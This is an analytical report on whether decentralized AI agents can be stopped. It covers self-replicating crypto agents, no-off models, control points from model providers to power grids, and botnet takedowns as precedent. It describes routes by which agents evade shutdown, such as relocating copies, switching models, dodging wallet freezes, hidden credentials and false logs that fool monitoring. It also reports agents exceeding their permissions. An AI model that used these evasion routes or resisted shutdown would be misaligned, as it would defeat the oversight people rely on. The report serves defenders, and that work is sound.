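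The agents largely died out without anyone halting them. By May 2025, only the original was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price* lists it as silent on X since January 2026, months before Hu and Rong described Spore.fun as an operational system. The program may still be running despite the silence, but little money is left to support it. In late November 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* showed the token down 99.92 percent from its peak, with a total value of about $62,000 and less than ten cents in daily trading.

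Spore.fun shows that an agent can hold its own money, pay for sealed computing and reproduce. It is weak evidence that nobody can stop such an agent, because at least two parties could. It also hardly tests whether an agent can support itself by doing useful work, because its agents' money came from speculation in their own tokens. An agent with a steady income from fraud might last longer.

### Models that no one can switch off alone

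Decentralization can also extend to training the model. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, where one company coordinates machines at several sites and can stop them all, from decentralized training, where many people contribute machines and nobody coordinates the whole. If a machine in a decentralized system fails, the others reorganize, continue and accept a replacement. As of mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training system, and the models trained from scratch over the internet had around 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Hu and Rong cite a newer model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained over the public internet by participants who did not have to trust each other.

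A model run on a peer-to-peer network may be hard to turn off. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) proposes a model in which participants earn a share by contributing computing power. Each machine holds only a fragment of the model, and the system prevents anyone from assembling a complete copy, because a buyer who had one could stop paying the participants. A few people can shut down an ordinary model by ordering a data centre to cut the power, but this one keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its fragments. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal.

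Payment makes the model harder to stop, because participants would have to give up income and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them. The more valuable the model becomes, the more income they would lose by refusing to take part. Long also worries that a sufficiently capable model might persuade people to contribute more machines.

However, the model could stop working before everyone left. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is split into 100 fragments and that ten different machines hold each one, for a total of 1,000 machines. If half of the machines leave at random, the chance that at least one copy of every fragment survives is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰⁰, or about 91 percent. If 80 percent leave, the chance falls below one in 80,000. Software that copies scarce fragments to new machines would make survival more likely, but a jointly held model is in one respect easier to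 stop than an open-weight model, which can run from any complete copy.

Long considers two emergency measures. Opponents could join a training run and deliberately submit bad updates until the model was useless. This would be expensive, because participants might have to put down a deposit that they lose if a spot check catches them. It would also fail if the system could verify every contribution with little computation, and it could not halt a model that had already finished training. Opponents could also physically disrupt the communications infrastructure, but this would affect everyone else who uses it.

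Long still expects this kind of training to reduce risk overall, because the training data and methods would be public, power would be less concentrated, and nobody could take the model away and remove its safeguards. He works for Pluralis Research, a company developing this technology. The last benefit depends on keeping the model in fragments, and he leaves the method for doing that to later work. Even if he is right about all three benefits, they would make a dangerous model less likely but no easier to stop.

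### How much of a network defenders must remove

Agents that work together need a network that stays connected. In 2000, Cohen and co-authors calculated how many members a network can lose at random before it breaks into disconnected pieces. That number depends on how many links the members have and how unevenly those links are spread.

Imagine following a randomly chosen link to the member at its end. Members with many links are more likely to be there, because more links lead to them. The average number of links of a member reached this way is K, the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number of links. One of those links is the one just followed, so K − 1 lead onward. If defenders remove a fraction f of all members at random, a fraction 1 − f of the onward links still lead somewhere. The network holds together while each step leads to more than one further member on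 average, or (1 − f)(K − 1) > 1. It breaks up when the two sides are equal, which gives the critical fraction:

f = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

In a large network whose links form at random, with an average of ten per member, the mean squared number of links is 110, so K is 110/10 = 11 and f is 1 − 1/10, or 90 percent. Smaller losses do surprisingly little damage. If defenders remove 8,000 of 10,000 members, about 1,600 of the remaining 2,000 can still reach one another. With an average of three links per member, the critical fraction falls to 67 percent.

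A star, in which every member connects only to a central hub, is much easier to break. Removing the hub cuts every member off from all the others, even if the network has a million members. But defenders have to know which member is the hub. If they remove ten members at random from a star of 1,000, they have a 1 percent chance of removing the hub. When the hub is a platform, defenders can find it easily because its address is widely known.

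Real peer-to-peer networks usually lie between these extremes. Some members have many more links than others, so defenders who can identify the best-connected members need to remove fewer than the formula suggests. But the formula also assumes the surviving members don't form new links, and software that replaces lost connections can repair the network while removals are still under way.

Breaking up the network ends coordination across it, but a disconnected agent still has its model, machine and money. Breaking up the network can be enough to stop a harm that depends on many agents dividing up the work, as the 1,200 OpenAI agents did through their message board in July 2026. It does much less against the fraudulent bakery, which doesn't need to coordinate with other agents and can keep taking orders from any customer who has its address. Small groups of agents that remain connected can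 also keep cooperating.

### Removing copies faster than they spread

If harmful agents copy themselves, the number of copies depends on a race between copying and removal. Suppose that copies multiply at a rate g per day and defenders remove them at a rate r. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is:

N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − r)t)

The population shrinks when r is greater than g, and its halving time is 0.693/(r − g). The following figures are invented, and all assume that copies grow at 5 percent a day.

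| Removal per day | Net change per day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −15% | The number halves every 4.6 days |
| 10% | −5% | The number halves every 13.9 days |
| 5% | 0 | The number stays the same |
| 3% | +2% | The number doubles every 35 days |

Defenders can find copies gradually, but they have to keep removing them. At 20 percent removal, 1,000 copies would fall to about 11 after 30 days. If the defenders then stopped, those 11 would grow back to 1,000 in 90 days. Decentralization can lower the removal rate r by making copies harder to notice, locate and shut down, and it might raise the growth rate g if agents can rent machines without anyone's approval.

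The model leaves out money, which may matter more than anything defenders do. Copies have to earn enough to pay for their machines, and if they compete for the same customers, growth will slow as their numbers rise. Spore.fun's agents stopped multiplying because their tokens lacked buyers. The removal rate won't stay constant either, because defenders tend to find the most conspicuous copies first and are left with the harder ones. A single event can also remove many copies at once, as the US order against Anthropic's two models might have done in June 2026 if the copies had relied on either of them. The model also assumes that copies can't return once none are left, but anyone who has saved the program can start it again. Botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control, offer a more realistic test.

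### When only some layers are decentralized

Hu and Rong argue that governance can fail even if no layer is fully decentralized, because partial decentralization compounds across layers. This is their reply to the objection that hardly any agents are decentralized in every respect, so defenders will nearly always have some chokepoint to use. An agent might run in an ordinary data centre today, but if it uses an open-weight model and holds its own money, its owner can move it when the authorities apply pressure. In their view, governance can fail simply because that option exists and is becoming cheaper.

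Defenders must complete six stages in sequence to halt harmful agent activity. If each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole halt succeeds only 53 percent of the time. If each succeeds 70 percent of the time, the figure is 12 percent. A design that makes every stage slightly harder can therefore make a complete halt much less likely, even though no single change looks serious.

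But the reasoning reverses for the services an agent needs. The fraudulent bakery needs all five, so losing any one can stop it. If defenders have only a 30 percent chance of being able to cut off each service, and these chances are independent, they have an 83 percent chance of being able to cut off at least one. Decentralizing four services does little for an agent that still depends entirely on a company for the fifth. Spore.fun's agents had sealed computing and their own wallets, but X could still have cut them off from most of their buyers.

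Whether partial decentralization compounds therefore depends on how easily an agent can replace what it loses. Hu and Rong's argument is strongest for computing, because one rented machine is much like another, and weaker for an audience or a reputation, which take time to rebuild. *Sovereign Agents* accounts for these differences with a scale of "infrastructural hardness", meaning how far the underlying technology resists intervention or collapse. Hu and Rong also concede that governments can still reach the makers of sealed processors and the communities that maintain blockchains. An agent may have its own model, key and wallet, but if it finds all its customers through one social network, it is about as easy to halt as any other account there until it finds customers elsewhere.

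## Control points that remain in decentralized agent systems

Even an agent that holds its own keys and runs an open-weight model needs chips, electricity, a network connection and a way to spend money. Each has a supplier who may be able to withdraw it. Two recent attempts to map these suppliers use different categories, but both conclude that halting an agent can require action in several places at once.

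### Eight layers and who controls them

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes levels of intervention from hardware up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to shut down an AI system but may not have helped develop it. An owner can usually choose between a narrow halt and a broad one. For example, a network company can block one address or cut the connections among many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A broad halt disrupts more bystanders but requires less precise knowledge of where the agent is.

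Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces through which the agent uses tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. A halt at any of these sites leaves something running or unfinished. If the model stops producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the agent loses one tool, the program may try another. If someone shuts down the program's server, other agents can still call the model, and someone can restart the program elsewhere. Perez adds in a note that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed another site, the channel through which the agents communicated. They had built their message board in a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read.

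No halt at any site reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending messages or taking payments.

This table combines the two approaches and adds some layers that matter on open networks, such as the sites that distribute models.

| Layer | Who controls it | Narrow halt | Broad halt | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that runs a closed model | Ban one account | Withdraw the model from everyone | Another provider, or an open-weight model |
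| Weight-hosting site | Hugging Face and similar sites | Remove one model | Remove a whole family of models | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Agent software and skill registry | The software's maintainers and the registry's operator | Remove one skill | Close the registry | Installed copies, and altered versions under other names |
| Cloud or home computer | A hosting company or the agent's owner | Stop one program | Close a customer's whole account | Restarting the program elsewhere |
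| Domain and network | Registrars and internet providers | Suspend one name or block one address | Disconnect a whole facility | A new name or address, or a connection that defenders missed |
| Payment | Banks, card companies and stablecoin issuers | Freeze one account or wallet | Pause all transfers of a token | Currencies that have no issuer |
| Chips | Chip makers and regulators | Let one chip's licence lapse (proposed) | Let the licences of many chips lapse (proposed) | Chips sold without the mechanism |
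| Electricity | Data centres, utilities and grid operators | Unplug one machine | Cut power to a building | Backup power, or a copy elsewhere |

Choosing among these layers takes information that defenders may lack. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, defenders would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The answers depend on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block the criminal's address or account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, defenders may need several broad measures, and the companies that control them may never have worked together.

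### Why open-weight models weaken the strongest layer

An agent that runs privately on an open-weight model avoids the monitoring and bans that a closed model's provider can impose. Hu and Rong cite a review in which Casper and co-authors describe sixteen unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of such models. The review concluded that the standard safety tools for closed models, such as filters, usage policies and central monitoring, give no reliable assurance when anyone can modify the model and use it without oversight. With LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, a person can cheaply change a model's behaviour on a single graphics chip without any cloud company knowing.

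Open-weight models can have dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. The attacks worked on six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

An agent that switches to an open-weight model usually gives up some ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this loss as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2,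 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Averages over longer periods are higher. Epoch AI puts the gap since January 2026 at four months on its index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

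The measured lag of open models may depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of date. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public questions. If the same is true of today's models, an agent that switches to an open model may lose more capability than would be expected from Raschka's figure of 93 days.

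The lag also limits how long a provider can keep an ability unavailable by withdrawing a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later. By November 4, anyone could download a model with a higher score. Even if Anthropic had never restored access, agents would have lacked that level of general ability for less than five months.

### The hardware needed to run a capable model

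Downloading a model is easier than running it, because its parameters have to fit in the memory of the machines that run it. In a compact format, each parameter takes up half a byte. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz, so it needs about 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a chip designed for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them could hold the parameters but would have almost no room left for computation, so in practice someone would need two servers with eight chips each. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes and fit on one such server. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up only about 14 gigabytes, and Hu and Rong note that it can run on a Mac Mini.

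Kryś and colleagues argue that open-weight models do not end control, because running them at scale still takes specialized chips, which are usually in data centres and cost more than most people can afford. That is true of an operation with thousands of busy agents. But the fraudulent bakery needs only one agent, which could share a hosted copy of the model with other customers or use a small model at home.

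Releasing a model's weights transfers much of the control over it from its developer to the companies that host it. These companies can also monitor and ban customers, but a banned customer can move to another company that hosts the same model.

Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, have less power than services that run models. They can stop new downloads but cannot control copies people already have. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone leaked it through a file-sharing network, and Meta could not recall it. None of the laws and standards that Perez surveyed is directed at these sites. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

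### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free program for running a personal agent. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025. Its earlier names include Clawdbot and Moltbot. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it can manage a calendar, summarize email and send reminders. Wikipedia describes messaging platforms as its main user interface, so people can give it tasks much as they would text a friend.

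The program usually runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, and the model can run there too. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarizes a test in which a user ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open-weight model, so no model provider was involved. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, and it could run commands on the computer. If it had begun to do damage, the computer's owner would have been best placed to stop it.

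Other parts of a typical setup depend on companies. Many users connect OpenClaw to a closed model because small local models are much less capable. Their instructions pass through a messaging service, which can suspend an account. They also download skills from a registry called ClawHub. Skills are packages of instructions and code that give the agent new abilities. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions. An agent that began on a home computer may therefore come to depend on a hosted service.

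OpenClaw's maintainers have little power over copies already installed. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Willison (2026) reported that Steinberger planned to transfer OpenClaw to an independent foundation. The project was still active in the autumn, when it released *v2026.10.1* (OpenClaw, 2026). If its maintainers stopped work or tried to withdraw it, anyone could continue from the public code under another name. Hu and Rong point out that people already circulate altered versions, such as Nano Claw, and can reconfigure this kind of software to behave differently in only hours.

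ClawHub's operators have dealt with harmful skills from early on. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined were malicious. The operators let users report suspicious skills, hid those that drew several reports, and began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware. These measures did not end the problem. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, including two that steal information from Macs. Removing a skill protects people who have not yet downloaded it, but those who already have it must delete it themselves.

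Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular alongside OpenClaw in late January 2026, is an ordinary website with a single operator. On January 31, the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook had left its database unprotected, allowing anyone to take over any agent's account. The operator took the site offline, fixed the flaw and reset every agent's access key. The operator could do this quickly because it controlled the central database, although the same database had put every account at risk.

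The shutdown stopped all activity on Moltbook, but the agents kept running on their owners' machines and could still use their owners' files and email. An agent that had picked up harmful instructions on Moltbook could have kept following them while the site was down. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, so a much larger company would decide on any future halt there.

A model provider can affect OpenClaw agents more directly. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped allowing subscribers to use their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw. It did this to manage demand for computing, not to stop a harmful agent, but the change affected every agent running on those plans without Anthropic needing access to any user's machine. Users could still pay for each request or switch to another model, so the change made these agents more expensive to run but didn't halt them.

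Revocation can also fail inside OpenClaw itself. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarizes a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. One lesson was that when someone withdraws an agent's permission, the software must also enforce the change on tasks already running. Otherwise, an agent that is deleting files in a folder could continue after its owner revokes its access. OpenClaw's developers have fixed all the problems they could act on, but only users who install the update get the fixes.

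### Freezing an agent's money

The issuer of the digital money in an agent's wallet can sometimes freeze it, even when only the agent holds the key and no bank can intervene. An agent that sells things priced in dollars has good reason to accept stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar each. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Both companies built their tokens' programs so that they can blacklist an address. The wallet still shows its balance, but nobody can move those tokens, even with the right key. The companies can also pause all transfers of a token, which would block a harmful agent's transfers along with everyone else's.

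Circle used the narrower power against Tornado Cash after the US sanctions of August 2022, freezing about 75,000 USDC at the sanctioned addresses.

To freeze the money of the bakery's agent, defenders of open networks need a payment address, which every customer it has cheated already has. This is an advantage over halting the agent at its computer, which they would first have to find. The bakery could give each customer a different address, but it would probably need to combine the money at some point to spend it, and those transfers would be visible on the blockchain.

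An agent that expects a freeze can exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, which no company issues or can freeze. This may take only minutes, so the issuer has to act first. The agent then risks a loss, because the price of bitcoin can fall sharply before the next hosting bill. An agent's owner who wants ordinary money in a bank account will usually have to use an exchange that checks customers' identities. Freezing therefore works better against owners who want to cash out than against an agent that spends everything on hosts that accept cryptocurrency.

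### Chips

Governments already restrict who can buy advanced chips, but Perez notes that export controls cover acquiring chips, not using them. A control on use would have to be built into the chip or the facility. Perez cites proposals for a security module that lets a chip work only while it has a valid licence key, which a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. To halt an agent, the manufacturer or regulator would refuse to renew the licences of the chips running it.

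*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several controls for data centres, including chip kill switches and limits on interconnects, the links through which chips exchange data. Limiting interconnects could be more selective than using a kill switch, because slow links would hamper only models that run on multiple chips. A model the size of Kimi K3 has to be spread over many chips that communicate constantly, while a 27-billion-parameter model on one chip would be unaffected.

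Chip controls could be powerful because few companies can make advanced chips, and an agent can't easily find a substitute. However, they would not affect chips already sold without the mechanism, and they would have to cover home computers to reach small models. Whoever issued the licences would also have power over a lot of computing unrelated to harmful agents.

### Why cutting electricity is a weak last resort

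Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. They place cutting power last in a series of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

1. The developer or deployer detects and monitors the system. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching carefully enough.
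2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system or revokes its credentials. This fails if the agent has accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
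5. Authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility. They have to reach many private companies, and a single missed connection can leave the agent online.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the power. This fails if the facility has backup power or the agent can use computers abroad.

In tests, AI agents have shown signs that they can get around the first control point, and they have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about, which undermines the second.

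Colgan and colleagues argue that the case for cutting power is strongest when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that someone can identify. In a catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The white paper's example is a mid-sized company that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot intervene because its licence gave it no control over the adapted agent or the agent's hardware.

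Even in this favourable case, officials would first need to know which building to cut off. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places where an agent might run are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than frontier training sites. Cutting power to a shared data centre would also disrupt its other tenants.

Cutting a data centre's grid connection may not shut it down. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost grid power and kept running on backup power. Officials would therefore need the operator's cooperation or access to the site, and an operator who cooperated could shut down the machines without involving the utility.

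Legal action is also slow. If the companies involved refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with the power grid as a weak backstop at best. People may disagree about whether the situation is serious enough to justify a shutdown, and a capable system could prolong the disagreement by deceiving or pressuring them. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating failures of the earlier steps as independent, because an AI system acting to avoid shutdown would try to cause all of them.

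The delay matters most if the agent can move. Copying Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes at 10 gigabits per second, for example, would take roughly 19 minutes. An agent whose model is already available elsewhere would need to move only its program, memory and keys, which could take seconds. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and they limit their analysis to agents that cannot. Cutting power is therefore an option mainly against systems that depend on hardware or a model they cannot quickly find elsewhere.

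### How long these control points may last

One view of these layers is that enough control points remain. Kryś and colleagues see the data centre as a concrete place to intervene against large-scale use of open-weight models, and companies still run the messaging services, app registries and stablecoins that many agents use. The other view, associated with Hu and Rong, is that control lasts only until cheaper substitutes arrive. They expect the hardware needed to run a capable model to keep getting cheaper as developers compress models and make them more efficient.

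Raschka's figures give the second reading some support, but they do not show open-weight models steadily catching up. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. For more than two years, substitutes for closed models have arrived after a delay of a few months. Throughout that time, providers of closed models have been able to halt agents that need the most capable models, but they have lost that control at each level of ability once open-weight models reached it.

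The best open-weight models have become harder to run on home hardware. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about seven times as many. But small models have improved, and many harmful tasks, such as taking orders for cakes and never delivering them, don't require the best model.

The second reading is therefore already largely true of small frauds. Their operators can change models, software and hosts within hours, so defenders gain more by freezing payments or cutting the agent off from its customers, because those are harder to replace. The first reading still holds for harms that require the abilities of frontier models, thousands of simultaneous copies or large amounts of ordinary money. That could change if peer-to-peer networks became able to run the largest models across many home computers at a useful speed, which Kryś and colleagues thought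 in 2025 might become possible.

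## Botnet takedowns, with and without a central server

Criminals who control a botnet can make its infected devices, or bots, steal passwords, send spam or overwhelm a website with traffic (a distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack). Botnets are the nearest precedent for a network of harmful agents because they consist of many machines that act automatically and against their owners' wishes. Police and security companies have tried to halt botnets since at least 2008, so there is evidence on which methods work and how long the effects last.

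### Seizing a command server

In the simplest design, every bot regularly contacts a command server for orders. The malware contains the server's domain name, which defenders can find by studying a captured copy. They can then ask the registrar or registry operator to suspend the name, or get a court order if the company refuses. Police may also seize the server or arrest the botnet's operator.

Defenders often redirect the domain name to their own computer instead of suspending it, a technique called sinkholing. The bots keep requesting commands but receive none, and the defenders' computer records their addresses. Sometimes defenders can also use the connection to remove the malware from the devices. In 2023, the FBI redirected the traffic of Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, through its own servers. According to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International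 Cyber Takedown*, the FBI then instructed the computers to download a program that uninstalled the malware.

Operators respond by making the server harder to block. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, describe the fight over Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008. Its bots generated 250 new domain names every day and tried to connect to them. The operators needed to register only one of these names to reach their bots, so defenders had to block them all. A group that included Microsoft and several domain registries mostly managed this, but two small mistakes in March 2009 let the operators update some of the bots to a version that generated 50,000 names a day. Blocking 99.9 percent of those would still have left 50 available.

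### The March 2026 seizures

On March 19, 2026, the US, Canada and Germany announced action against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the four had infected more than three million devices, mostly webcams, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators sold access to other criminals. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports more than 316,000 attack commands across the four. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record.

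Investigators from the US Defense Department carried out conventional, court-approved seizure warrants against domains registered in the US, virtual servers and other infrastructure. Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators at the same time. The Justice Department thanked 20 companies and other organizations for their help, including Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and PayPal. None of this required the owners of the three million devices to cooperate.

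Central servers had let very few people control all of these devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site on computer crime, reported that the two main suspects were a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old living in Germany. Seizing the servers did not fix the weaknesses that Kimwolf had exploited, and the site also reported that several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices.

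Kimwolf's operators had already begun moving away from ordinary domain names. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* cites a finding by the Chinese security lab XLab that unknown parties took down Kimwolf's command domains at least three times in December 2025. The operators then began using the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version of Kimwolf built around this directory on February 3, 2026, about six weeks before the March seizures.

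This version looks up its command server's address in the blockchain directory. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, thousands of computers hold copies of the record, and police have no company to serve with a removal order. The malware reaches the directory through five public gateways, which it tries in random order. If they all fail, it uses a server hidden behind Tor, a network that conceals its servers' locations. Police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May 2026, but CyberScoop could not establish whether the same people had written the new version. It is also unclear how many devices run this version, so its existence does not prove that the March operation failed.

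Registrars cannot disrupt the new design, but it still depends on other companies. Each gateway has an operator who could refuse to look up Kimwolf's record. Blocking the gateways entirely would affect lawful users, and Unit 42 recommends watching for suspicious requests from TV boxes and similar devices instead. The command servers also need hosting. Unit 42 linked 22 addresses to the botnet, all on one network in Saint Petersburg, where a US warrant has little force.

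A similar botnet, Glassworm, used four channels to reach its command servers. *Disrupting Glassworm*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes one channel that stored server addresses in transactions on the Solana blockchain and another that used BitTorrent's peer-to-peer lookup system. CrowdStrike disrupted all four together in May 2026. Defenders can still target the machine at an address stored on a blockchain, even though nobody can delete the address itself.

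### Sinkholing a network that has no server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others and exchanges messages with them. The operator gives an order to a few bots, which pass it on to others. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in Mozi, a botnet of routers and similar devices. When one Mozi bot asks another for the addresses of more machines, it has a one-in-three chance of receiving a file with the operator's current instructions instead.

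Bots in these networks have to accept messages from unknown machines, so researchers who have worked out the protocol can pose as bots. They can gradually map the network by asking each machine for its list of peers, or they can wait for machines to contact them. Böck and colleagues used the first method to track Mozi and a related botnet, Hajime, for more than eight months.

Defenders can also use this access to attack the botnet by sending bots false peer lists that contain the addresses of the defenders' own computers, until the bots have no other contacts. In 2013, Rossow and co-authors studied how well peer-to-peer botnets resist this kind of attack. The formula for breaking up a network by removing random members does not apply, because every machine stays online and only its list of contacts changes.

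One of the best-known operations of this kind targeted GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole passwords and other credentials, in 2014. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) explains that the bots exchanged peer lists with one another but fetched their orders through certain bots that the operator had chosen as relays. As a fallback, a bot that could not reach any peer, or had received no update for a week, tried 1,000 domain names, newly generated each week, until it found one that worked.

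Defenders therefore had to act against several parts of the system at once. They worked out how the bots generated domain names, sinkholed those names in advance, and spread a peer list that prevented the operator from introducing new peers. According to CrowdStrike, the defenders also disrupted the operator's back-end systems so that he could not regain control in the first few hours.

Sinkhole records showed an average of 95,000 addresses a day in about 212 countries. This is only a rough guide to the number of infected machines, because one machine can use several addresses and several machines can share one. In 2015, Asghari and colleagues described the operation as more of a "tug of war" than a final takedown.

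### Sality

Sality appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and later became a peer-to-peer botnet. Its operator used it to install other malware, which for the last eight years was mainly EggJagger. When someone copies a cryptocurrency address, EggJagger replaces it with one belonging to the operator. On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners cut the operator off from more than 15,000 infected machines.

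CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains the method. Every Sality bot kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach directly over the internet. Every 40 minutes, it checked whether they responded, and it eventually dropped those that did not. CrowdStrike manipulated these checks to make the bots drop the real super peers, then filled the empty lists with its own computers. It began with the super peers because they carried most of the network's messages. Most of the other bots were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to check in.

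Sality was vulnerable because it accepted any reachable machine that followed the protocol. Its operator could not easily fix this, because an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files, which would have split the botnet in two. The protocol had therefore not changed in 20 years.

The bots checked files more strictly, installing only those that carried the operator's cryptographic signature. This is probably why CrowdStrike isolated the machines but did not remove the malware, which the FBI had done with Qakbot. Without the operator's key, CrowdStrike could not have signed a removal program that the bots would install.

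The operation took much more preparation than its size suggests. A CrowdStrike researcher called it the company's most complex botnet takeover (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Europol, the EU's police agency, dated the start of the work to 2017 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*).

| | March 2026 seizures | Sality |
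|---|---|---|
| Design | Command servers | Peer-to-peer |
| Infected devices | More than 3 million | More than 15,000 |
| Method | Seizing domains and servers | False peer lists, and seizing domains linked to the botnet |
| Stated legal basis | Court-approved seizure warrants | Domain seizures, with no court order mentioned for the false peer lists |
| Countries whose authorities took part | US, Canada, Germany | US, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania |
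| Other partners | 20 companies and other organizations, Dutch police, Europol | CrowdStrike, the Shadowserver Foundation, Europol, Eurojust and unnamed partners |
| Suspected operators | One under arrest by May 2026 | Unidentified and at large |

The legal basis for the false peer lists is less clear than that for the March seizures. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* credits CrowdStrike with carrying out the sinkholing with the authorities, but it doesn't identify the law that allowed this. The operation changed data on thousands of computers whose owners typically did not know about the infection. Changing a virus's data may be uncontroversial, but such changes would be harder to justify if the owners had installed the software themselves.

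By August 2026, Sality had already lost most of its machines. Techzine's *Police take down 23-year-old Sality botnet* reports that Sality had infected a million devices at its peak, so the operation reached about 1.5 percent as many. Kapko reports more than 11 million devices over 23 years, but Techzine describes this figure as the number of internet addresses linked to the botnet, which may far exceed the number of devices.

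The machines also remain infected, and CrowdStrike warns that the malware on them is still active. EggJagger could therefore keep sending victims' payments to the operator, who had stolen an estimated $150,000 or more this way. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, is working with internet providers to find and warn the owners. CrowdStrike considers the botnet irrecoverable, but Martin notes that the operator may try to rebuild it or develop a replacement.

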